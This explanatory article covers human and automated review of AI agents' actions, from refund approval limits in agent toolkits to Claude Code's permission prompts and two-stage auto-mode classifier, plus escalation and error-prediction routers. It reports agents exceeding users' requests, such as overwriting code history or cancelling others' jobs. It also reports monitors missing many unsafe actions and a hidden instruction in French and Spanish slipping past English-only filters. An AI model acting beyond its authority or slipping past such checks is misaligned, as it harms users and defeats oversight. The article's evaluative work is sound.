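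When a firm rates its tools by risk, as OpenAI's guide to building agents recommends, it should also consider the account permissions each one needs. The guide gives no formula, but the invented shop might rate its tools like this:

| Tool | Access it needs | Can the shop undo it? | Cost if wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read orders | Nothing to undo | None | Low |
| Issue store credit | Change a customer's balance | Until the customer spends it | Up to the credit | Medium |
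| Refund a card | Move money | Rarely | Up to the order's price | High |

The guide doesn't specify how much evidence a firm needs before it trusts the agent with large refunds, but the rule of three gives a rough answer. If reviewers check the AI's first 600 refunds and find no mistakes, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% are wrong. If each check costs $3, it could then stop checking refunds below $600. A new version of the AI would need a new test.

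### An approval, step by step

Suppose a customer returns a $420 mixer and the shop reviews all refunds above $150. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how its toolkit for developers handles such a case. The steps would be:

1. The AI calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, $420.
2. The software applies the approval rule. Because $420 is above the limit, it doesn't run the tool.
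3. The software records the pending call and pauses the run, meaning the AI's work on this request.
4. The shop stores the paused run, so a reviewer can decide minutes or days later.
5. The reviewer approves or rejects the call.
6. The software resumes the same run from where it stopped. After an approval, the tool pays the $420 and the AI tells the customer.

In simplified code, the rule and the tool might look like this:

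```
function needs_review(call):
    return call.amount > 150

tool refund(order_id, amount)   # ask a person first if needs_review
    pay(order_id, amount)
```

The current toolkit accepts a condition like this. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual page for the Python version, a developer can require approval for every call or supply a function that decides call by call. The function receives the details of the call, and it could also look up the order to apply separate limits or a running total.

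The manual's example of a condition is a keyword rule that holds an email for approval if the subject line contains "refund". An email with the subject "Good news about your order" could contain a promise of a $420 refund in its body and go out unchecked.

The reviewer may also see very little. In a sample program in the TypeScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the approval question includes only the agent's name, the tool and the details of the call. A reviewer who sees only "Refund, order 5512, $420" can't tell whether the customer is owed the money. The shop itself has to add the order record and the conversation.

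An "always approve" option, if the developer offers one, can cancel the limit. A reviewer's decision normally covers a single call, but this option approves every later call to the same tool in that run. If a reviewer chose it for a $160 refund, the AI could then refund $4,000 in the same run without another review. The approval stays in effect even if the shop stores the run and reloads it later. A shop therefore shouldn't offer this option for refunds.

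When a reviewer rejects a refund call, the software notifies the AI with a message that the shop can write, for example "The return period ended in May. Offer a repair." The AI then answers the customer in its own words. The approval rule doesn't check that answer, so the AI could still say that the refund is on its way.

The model or the tools may change while a run waits for a reviewer, so OpenAI advises developers to store a version number with each paused run. The order may change too, so the refund tool should check just before it pays that nobody has refunded the customer in the meantime. If no reviewer answers, the safest default is not to pay. OpenAI gives that advice for security work, and it suits refunds equally well.

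### What the limit repairs

The AI has to make the same tool call to carry out the promise "We'll put the $60 back on your card" whether it wrote that promise in English or Spanish. The tool call lists the amount in its own field, so the rule doesn't have to find it in a sentence or work out whether "1.500" means one and a half or fifteen hundred. The shop still has to make sure the rule and the payment system use the same currency and unit.

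Putting the limit on the refund action also removes most false alarms. A correct statement of the refund policy or a link titled "Returns and Refund Policy" triggers no payment, so the rule doesn't flag it. The shop gets fewer false alarms and misses fewer actual payments, and it couldn't do both by lengthening or shortening its word list.

Limiting the refund action also takes much less reviewing time. If 300 refunds a week exceed $150 and each takes about seven minutes to check, reviewers need 35 hours a week, compared with 630 for the three-word list. But the two rules catch different kinds of errors. If 2% of those refunds are wrong, the limit would stop about six wrong payments a week, while the list flags 840 faulty replies.

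The AI fills in the refund amount, but this does little harm because the rule checks the same amount that the shop pays. Other fields are less safe. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes an example rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The rule reads the date from the tool call, and AWS notes elsewhere in the article that the AI supplies such details. If the AI gave last week's date for a four-month-old order, the rule would allow the refund. The shop should take the date from its order records instead.

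### Promises that never reach the tool

A limit on the refund tool can't flag a reply that promises a refund if the AI never calls the tool. A human support agent can make the same kind of promise. *Help! Amazon said "yes" to a $179 refund* (Elliott, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to return a pair of shoes months after buying them. An Amazon support agent, apparently a person, emailed that "$179 will be refunded to your original payment within 24-48 hours." The money didn't arrive, and Amazon then refused to pay because the return period had ended and another company had sold the shoes. After Elliott, a consumer advocate, intervened, Amazon paid the $179 and added a $50 credit.

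If an AI had written that email without calling the refund tool, a limit on the tool would have missed it. The invented shop's word list would have missed it too, because it contains "refund" but not "refunded". A rule that looked for sums above $150 in the text would have flagged it. A limit on the action therefore misses some faults that a cruder rule would catch.

The Air Canada answer would also have passed, because the chatbot only described a refund procedure. A false claim of a five-year warranty would have passed for the same reason. OpenAI's guide suggests calling in a person after repeated failures, such as several failed attempts to understand a customer. That doesn't help here, because when an AI confidently invents a warranty term, the software has no failure to count.

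The AI can give away as much through other tools as through the refund tool. Suppose it can't refund a $300 mixer without approval but can order a replacement. In trying to satisfy the customer, it may send a second mixer. The shop can prevent this by applying the same limit to every tool that gives something away, using the price of the item for replacements and the face value for credits. It has to remember to apply the limit to any such tool it adds later.

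To catch false claims that a refund has gone through, software has to check the reply against the payment records. When a reply says "We've sent your refund", the software can look for a matching payment and flag the reply only if there isn't one. At the invented shop, that would flag only the 14 false cases out of 100. The software still has to recognize the claim in whatever words the AI uses, so it will miss some paraphrases. But it can search for claims much more broadly than a plain keyword rule can, because true claims have a matching payment and aren't sent to a reviewer.

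### Checks that skip part of a chain

Some firms divide the work among several AI agents. One might sort incoming requests, another handle refunds and a third write the reply. In OpenAI's toolkit, a check on incoming text runs only for the first agent in the chain, and a check on outgoing text runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. A text check attached to the refund agent in the middle would therefore never run.

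A check attached to a tool runs when an agent calls that tool. OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the real-world effect. Approvals also apply to every agent in the chain, so if the refund agent calls a tool that needs approval, the whole run pauses, even if a different agent started it.

Another reason to put the limit on the tool is that an approval rule always runs before the tool does. Text checks run at the same time as the main agent by default, according to OpenAI's guide, so a filter might detect a fraudulent request only after the AI has called the refund tool. Developers can make the filter finish first, but the customer then waits longer.

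### Amazon's refund agents

On November 30, 2026, AWS launched Resolutions, a support agent feature that handles returns. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, reports that it can verify the order, confirm that the customer received the wrong item, generate a return address and issue the refund. It brings in a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the company has approved or the case requires human judgment. The first condition is a money threshold on the refund action. The second is much harder to test, because it requires recognizing that a case needs judgment.

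A year earlier, AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) had already announced that its AI support agents could process refunds without a person during a self-service chat.

A firm can enforce such limits with AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, software outside the agent checks each tool call against the firm's written policies, blocks any call that no policy permits, and logs every decision. These policies can allow or refuse a refund, but refusing a refund doesn't hold it for a person to review, so the firm also needs a way to get approval.

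In an article about claims handling, AWS suggests letting the agent act alone on routine cases and requiring a person's approval for exceptions. A newer type of AWS policy can require an approval earlier in the same session before the agent makes a transfer. It can also keep a running total under a budget, but only within one session. If a customer split a $420 refund across three chats, the total would start from zero each time.

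A third method puts the refund inside a fixed procedure. AWS now lets an AI agent start a company's existing refund process, according to *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* (최, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. The agent decides when to start the process and supplies the order number and the reason. The process then checks whether the customer qualifies, gets a manager's approval and makes the payment, and the agent can't skip or reorder those steps. The eligibility check improves on a limit alone because it can stop a wrong $60 refund as well as a wrong $600 one. How much it helps depends on whether the process checks the agent's stated reason against the company's records.

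### The case for fixed rules

AWS argues that firms shouldn't rely on an AI model to enforce its own limits, because the model may invent facts or follow a command hidden in a message. A fixed rule outside the model always gives the same decision for the same request. An auditor without technical training can read the rule, and software can prove some things about it, such as that it blocks every refund another rule was meant to allow. AWS accepts that people will always have a role in critical decisions, but warns that relying mainly on their approval leads to fatigue.

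An engineer writing for freeCodeCamp makes a similar case for routing support tickets. In the engineer's system, an ordinary function decides whether the AI may answer, and fifteen tests cover every branch of it. A model in the same role could change its decisions after an update, even if nobody had changed the firm's code. It might also lean toward answering, because a model that has to both decide and answer tends to conclude that it can answer. These are one engineer's judgments rather than measurements, but they are good reasons not to let the model control a spending limit.

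Proofs about a rule's code don't show that the rule makes the right decision. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code allows only amounts below $500, so it would always refuse a refund of exactly $500. An auditor could spot this error in a single line, and one test at $500 would expose it, so the example also supports the case for readable rules. A wrong limit is harder to find. No proof about the code can show that $500 is the right limit, or that a customer who asks for $80 is owed it.

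Fixed rules work best when the firm decides the correct answer. The shop can decide whether an AI may pay $420 without asking, and a rule can apply that decision exactly. But whether the customer is entitled to the $420 depends on the order, the policy and what happened to the mixer, so a rule based only on the amount will be wrong about some customers even if it is applied consistently.

The engineer's system came 9th of 1,349 entrants in a 24-hour programming contest. It scored well for technical design, but accuracy was the weakest of its four scores. The engineer blamed the data, because every rule and cutoff had been tuned on just ten labeled tickets. The patterns for catching malicious instructions covered only English, but one contest ticket hid such an instruction in French and Spanish text. The decision function was fixed, but it relied on risk labels from an earlier step, so a wrong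 label would lead to a wrong decision every time. If entering again, the engineer would label 30 to 50 tickets by hand before writing any code to tune the rules.

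## Permission prompts in coding assistants: what too many flags do to reviewers

A refund limit pauses only the tool calls above a certain sum. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, originally asked the user by default to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. One programming task can involve dozens of commands, so a user could spend the day answering similar approval requests.

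Users can reduce the number of prompts by writing pattern rules. Anthropic's documentation describes "allow" rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt, "ask" rules, which always prompt the user, and "deny" rules, which block the command. These are trigger rules, and the reviewer is the user who gave the assistant its task. They have the same weakness as the invented shop's word list, because they match only a command's wording. An ask rule for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, misses a push written in another form.

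### How users answer the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is the vendor's own figure, published in August to explain why an automatic check was replacing the prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes, so they do read some requests closely. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while they have little reason to object to a command that runs the tests.

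Many users have turned off most permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed something nearly as broad, such as any Python program. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with an allow rule, so either 48% or 24% of users could have an almost unlimited rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

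A rule that flags every command has a recall of 100%, but users who get tired of the prompts can switch to a rule that flags almost nothing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired.

Developers who carefully review a coding assistant's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the assistant's code, not clearly different from the 67% among the rest. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a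 security or privacy problem with these assistants, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used the tools.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic planted harmful commands to measure what share of them reviewers catch. Approval rates and surveys can't measure this, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were harmful. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran its model-based check on the same commands.

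| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped only six more than the check alone.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

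The study is limited as evidence about real work because the testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after catching one. Readers also need a false alarm rate to interpret the 89%, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

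Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence, because they cover only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The two groups of users may also have been doing different kinds of work.

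### How a longer list can stop fewer faults

A flagged fault still reaches the customer if the reviewer approves it. The share of all faults that a firm stops is therefore

faults stopped = recall of the rule × reviewer catch rate

The invented shop's three-word list has a recall of 60%. If reviewers notice half of the faults they see, the shop stops 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%, of all faults.

If reviewers notice less as the queue grows, adding keywords to the list can make the shop catch fewer faults. The table uses the shop's three lists with invented catch rates.

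| List | Drafts flagged a day | Recall | Catch rate | Faults stopped, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 500 | 35% | 80% | 56 |
| Original | 1,800 | 60% | 50% | 60 |
| Wide | 3,200 | 80% | 30% | 48 |

The wide list flags 40 more faults than the original list, but the shop stops 12 fewer. To stop more than it did with the original list, its reviewers would have to catch over 37.5% of the faults the wide list flags. Hiring more reviewers would let each one read fewer drafts, but 19 out of 20 flagged drafts would still be harmless, and reviewers who rarely find a fault may stop looking.

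Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors when two drugs may interact. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites a study in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical center whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant, and the center cut the number of alerts by 75%. But doctors who override an alert aren't always ignoring the danger. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. In about 60% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient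 or adjust the dose as recommended. An override rate, like a 97% approval rate, therefore doesn't measure how often people missed a real problem.

### Why 13.6% is the wrong figure for refund reviewers

A shop's refund reviewers could catch a larger or smaller share of faults than the testers' 13.6%. They should be more attentive, because checking replies is their job, whereas a developer answers prompts while trying to finish something else. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous from their text alone, while a false refund reply can look exactly like a true one until the reviewer opens the order.

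Other experiments have found much higher rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an AI through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information the prompt contained.

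| Experiment | Unsafe requests per person | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted command | 1 in a whole session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | about 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with history and consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |

People stopped a larger share of unsafe requests when such requests were common, perhaps because they expected to find some. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. In the invented shop's queue, about one draft in 15 is faulty, a much smaller share than that of unsafe requests in either of the experiments with high catch rates.

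The volunteers who did best in Hossain's experiment saw the user's original instruction, the relevant earlier steps and a sentence describing what the action would do. They took 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 for those who saw only a short description, and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests (86% instead of 92%). Most of the improvement came from having more information. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain log, in time order, had a catch rate of 67.5%, and the difference between that and the best group's 76% could be chance. So for a pending refund, showing the reviewer the order record and the conversation probably matters more than how the screen arranges them.

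Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They answered about 11 prompts instead of 18 but stopped only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The experiment was too short to show much about fatigue after hundreds of prompts, but it does show that people can approve too much even when they get relatively few.

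A shop can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting faults, as Anthropic did. It could add 100 drafts with known faults to the queue over a month and count how many the reviewers stop. The software must keep these drafts from going out even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers stop 50, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 40% to 60%. The planted faults should resemble the AI's real mistakes, because reviewers would probably catch a refund far above an item's price more often than a wrong warranty date.

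### A quick filter followed by a slower check

Anthropic's replacement for most of the prompts is called auto mode. A model decides whether each action may go ahead, and the user sees a prompt only in certain cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains how the check works. Some actions, such as reading a file, don't go through it. For the others, it has two stages:

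1. A model gives a yes-or-no answer without any written reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
2. If the first answer is to block, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. The software blocks the action only if this second answer is also to block.

The first stage uses little enough compute to run on every action that needs checking. The second uses more, but runs only on the small share that the first flags. Both read the user's messages and the assistant's commands, but not the assistant's explanations, which might make a bad command sound reasonable.

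Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions.

| Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by staff's assistants | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only cancel flags, so it can never reduce misses. It is useful because in these tests it removed about 95% of the false alarms but, judging by the 52 real cases, only about 11% of the correct flags. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the share of flags that are correct would rise from about 1% after the first stage to about 17% after both. The miss rate, also about 17%, is uncertain because it comes from only about nine missed actions, and its 95% range is roughly 8% to 30%.

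A shop could use a keyword rule as the first of two stages. The invented shop's wide list flags 3,200 drafts a day, 160 of them faulty. Reviewing all 3,200 would take 160 hours. Suppose a model then checked each flagged draft against the policy and the payment records, and canceled the same share of false flags and the same share of correct flags as Anthropic's second stage. About 285 drafts would remain, half of them faulty, and reviewing them would take 14 hours. Recall would fall from 80% to 71%, still above the original list's 60%. Nobody has shown that a second stage would work this well on refund replies. The first stage should flag freely because the second stage can't recover a fault that the first one missed.

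When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the assistant gets the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt by the assistant and takes none of the user's time.

Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions the check let through, it had correctly detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. According to the engineering post, auto mode improves on having no checks but may be a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

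### Much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 tasks that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. For example, a user might ask the assistant to cancel "the stale jobs" on a shared computer system where some jobs belong to other people. The assistant attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the unsafe ones went through.

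That figure includes actions the check didn't examine. Among the 160 it did examine, it blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions and 31.9% of the safe ones, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rates directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous and Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work. They tested one model in April 2026 on artificial tasks. They also didn't ask people to judge the same actions, so the test can't show whether a person would have done better.

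A newer test suggests that much of the problem was missing information. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of three assistants. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 unsafe actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and OpenAI Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). Each check judged only its own assistant's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products.

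For 132 of the 143 unsafe actions, the rule that made the action unsafe appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the assistant had looked up. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the assistant could delete, and ran the checks again on the same actions. Miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checks also blocked fewer safe actions. When the assistants repeated the full tasks with these limits stated, none attempted an unsafe action. The added sentences came from the test's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions may not be.

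Using a stronger model was less effective and didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 safe actions, the number it wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

A shop that uses a model to check refunds should expect similar trouble if its written policy leaves out some of the rules.

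Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can also keep ask rules for particular commands, which trigger a prompt even if the model would have allowed the action. If a user keeps only a few such rules, the prompts should be rare enough to read.

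## Intercom's trained router: replacing the keyword list with a model

Customer-service firms also have to choose between fixed rules and a model when deciding which conversations an AI should pass to a person. For its support agent, Fin, Intercom built a router, a model trained on past conversations to decide when to bring in a person. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) explains how it works. Fin has more than 30,000 business customers, according to Salesforce (2026), which finished buying the company in September.

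Each time a customer writes, the router decides whether Fin should answer, ask whether the customer would like to talk to a person, or hand the conversation over at once. It bases this decision on the conversation so far and the firm's instructions. It doesn't see a draft answer, so it can't check whether one is right. It would have had no reason to stop the Air Canada chatbot, because a polite question about bereavement fares gives no sign that the answer will be wrong. A router like this can replace a keyword list that searches customers' messages, such as BIK's, but not one that searches the AI's replies.

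### From a prompted model to a classifier

Intercom's first version was a large language model with written instructions. It chose one of the three options, gave a reason and named any of the firm's plain-language guidelines that applied, such as "Escalate immediately if the user expresses anger about billing". Fixed code prevented some mistakes, such as offering to hand over to a person twice in a row. This version worked well, but it was slow, and Intercom had little control over how much confidence a handover required.

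The team trained smaller language models on 100,000 conversations in several languages, using the large model's decisions as the correct answers, and these reached 97% accuracy. It then tried a text classifier, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The classifier was 98% accurate on English conversations without guidelines. But by then 75% of Fin's traffic involved guidelines, and the classifier couldn't identify which guideline it had applied.

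The final version is a single classifier, trained on 4 million examples, that predicts the decision, the reason (from eight categories) and the applicable guidelines at once. The guidelines are part of its input. The classifier turns each piece of the text into a list of numbers that reflects its context, averages the lists for each guideline, and converts the average into a probability that the guideline applies. If a firm has told Fin to hand over questions about specific orders and a customer asks about order #12345, the router hands the conversation over and outputs that guideline. A manager who sees too many hand-offs can use this output to find the guideline that caused them.

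On Intercom's evaluation set, the decision was right 97.4% of the time and the reason 97%. In use, the classifier handles about 90% of cases, with accuracy above 98%. The other 10%, mostly very long or complex conversations, go to a large language model. Claude Code's two-stage check also uses its slower model for only a minority of cases, but it selects those that look dangerous, while Intercom selects those its classifier can't handle well.

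Firms can still use fixed rules alongside the router. According to Perrott, they can have Fin hand over whenever an order total exceeds a limit. Under one of Perrott's sample guidelines, Fin hands over if a customer writes "ridiculous" or "waste of time". A firm can have up to 100 guidelines active at a time.

In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe another customer-service system that combines a language model with fixed rules. The model chooses between answering, asking a question and handing over, while ordinary code limits the number of questions and enforces the hand-off rules. They argue that systems that apply rules first trigger them too often when customer data is unreliable, but they didn't measure the hand-off decisions separately.

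### What 97.4% accuracy can hide

Suppose 3% of customer messages need a person. A router that never hands a message to a person would be right 97% of the time. The table shows three imaginary routers on 10,000 messages, 300 of which need a person. For simplicity, it leaves out the option of offering the customer a person.

| Router | Handed over | Handed over correctly | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
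|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hands over | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 97.0% |
| Hands over rarely | 160 | 100 | 63% | 33% | 97.4% |
| Hands over often | 500 | 270 | 54% | 90% | 97.4% |

The last two routers make 260 mistakes each, so they have the same accuracy as Intercom's. But one leaves 200 customers without the person they need, and the other leaves 30.

Yarullin doesn't report precision, recall or the share of messages that need a person, so readers can't tell which of these routers Intercom's resembles. A router with 97.4% accuracy must have a recall of at least 87% if 20% of messages need a person, but its recall could be as low as 13% if only 3% do.

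The 98% figure is also a smaller improvement on 97.4% than it seems, because it leaves out the hardest tenth of the cases. If both figures came from the same conversations, the classifier would be right on less than 92% of that tenth. Yarullin gives no accuracy for the language model that handles those cases.

The labels treated as correct answers may also contain errors. In the first round of training, they were the large model's own decisions. Yarullin doesn't say who labeled the 4 million examples or the evaluation set, but calls the large model the classifier's "teacher", which suggests that it labeled many of them. If it also labeled the evaluation set, 97.4% is how often the classifier agrees with the large model. If the large model is right 95% of the time, the classifier's true accuracy could then be anywhere from 92.4% to 97.6%.

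Yarullin reports that the classifier often made better decisions than the large model. Intercom's team also studied conversations where the two disagreed, which is a good way to find mistakes that only one of them makes. But a model trained on another's decisions probably copies many of its mistakes, and studying disagreements can't reveal mistakes they share. To find shared mistakes, people would have to label a random sample of conversations without seeing either model's decision.

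Intercom also compared the old and new routers on live traffic. With the new one, Fin made the decision half a second faster, each resolved conversation cost about 3% less, and Fin resolved a larger share of conversations. Yarullin calls the last increase statistically significant but doesn't give its size. A router that hands over less often leaves more conversations for Fin to resolve, so the share could rise even if some customers gave up on reaching a person. Confirmed resolutions also rose, which makes that explanation less likely. A count of customers who asked for a person and didn't get one would show how often the router failed to hand over when asked.

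None of these tests compares the router with a keyword list, because Intercom's starting point was already a language model.

### Keyword rules against language models as labelers

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a study of software projects, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) do make that comparison, though on a different task. They wanted to know why developers change code that AI agents have written. They sorted 5,303 code changes into four purposes, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, once with keyword rules and once with each of three language models. They then compared the results with a person's labels for 618 of the changes.

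They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa solves the problem with accuracy described above. The router that never hands over has 97% accuracy but a kappa of 0, while the two imaginary routers with 97.4% accuracy have kappas of 0.42 and 0.66.

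| Compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules and a person | 0.38 |
| Each language model and a person | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| The three models combined and a person | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Two people (on 100 of the changes) | 0.68 |

The language models agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. On the 76 changes that both people labeled the same way, the models gave that label 84% to 87% of the time, and the keyword rules gave it 57% of the time.

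The keyword rules checked for standard prefixes and then for 86 patterns, giving priority to signs of a fault. One developer wrote "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". The rules labeled this a fault repair because of the word "fix", but the change only tidied the layout of 128 lines. Two of the three models correctly classified it as an improvement to working code. The models did about as well when they received only the developer's message, so their advantage didn't come from having more input.

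Under the keyword rules, developers seemed to change code written by one AI agent, Devin, for different reasons than they changed code written by people. This difference did not appear with any of the language models.

Labeling every change with all three models cost about $47, or 0.3 cents per label, while the invented shop pays $1.25 for a three-minute check by a person.

Rahman and colleagues point out that another team's system scored 0.94 on 100 changes using carefully built rules, with a language model for unclear cases, so the result doesn't show that keyword rules always do badly. The task was to recognize what a message is about, which is similar to detecting whether a customer is asking for a person. A language model should therefore beat a word list in a hand-off router too. Spotting a false reply about a refund, however, still requires the payment records.

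### Routing by the chance that the AI is wrong

To choose replies for review, a router has to estimate the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Bachar and colleagues built such a router for an AI that decides whether online posts break rules about hate, violence and similar subjects. The AI answers with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the rule's definition doesn't settle the case. The router then uses three kinds of signals:

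- **Probabilities.** Before it outputs a digit, the AI assigns a probability to each one. An AI that gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49% is nearly undecided, even though its answer is a plain "yes".
- **Stated confidence.** The AI also reports how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Inconclusive answers.** A 2 or a 3 is an open admission that the AI can't decide.

A second model uses these signals to estimate the probability that the AI is right. It is a simple regression, trained on a few thousand decisions that people had marked as right or wrong. If the probability is below a cut-off, a person decides instead.

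The two inconclusive answers need different fixes. If the evidence is missing, a more experienced reviewer can look at the case. If the definition is unclear, somebody should rewrite the policy, or reviewers will keep facing the same question. In a shop, a missing order record would be the first kind of problem, and a return policy that doesn't mention opened packages would be the second.

Bachar and colleagues tested the method on nine AI models. GPT-4o mini made about 900 decisions on the test set of text posts, 150 of them wrong. The table compares the second model with the best single signal, the gap between the two highest probabilities. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the scores the researchers reported.

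| Router | Reviews | Errors caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 331 | 117 | 35% | 78% |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | 71% | 70% |

The second model caught slightly fewer errors with fewer than half the reviews. Bachar and colleagues report that it cut the expected cost from $132 to $38, using this formula:

cost = missed errors × cost of an error + caught errors × (cost of a review − cost of an error) + needless reviews × cost of a review

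They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. But the formula counts the benefit of a caught error twice, because the first term already excludes caught errors and the second term subtracts their cost again. Without that subtraction, the cost is about $118 for the second model and $207 for the single signal, compared with $127 if nobody reviews anything.

The second model still costs much less than the single signal, but it saves little compared with trusting the AI. This is because, under the expected-loss rule, a review at these prices is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 64%, and the second model's precision is barely higher, at 71%. If a review cost only a tenth as much as an error, the two routers would cost about $51 and $56. Both would then be well worth having, and the simple one would be nearly as good as the other.

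The results for short videos were mixed. For three of the nine AI models, the second model cost as much as the best single signal or slightly more.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, also found little difference in accuracy between a trained error predictor and a simpler method. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, where they work, two versions of an AI check whether a photo is suitable as a product's main image. One answers directly and the other reasons first. The trained router learned from 6,550 labeled photos to predict when each version would be wrong. It reached 82.8% accuracy while sending 21.7% of photos to people. A router that used only the AI's stated confidence reached 82.0% while sending 20.0%.

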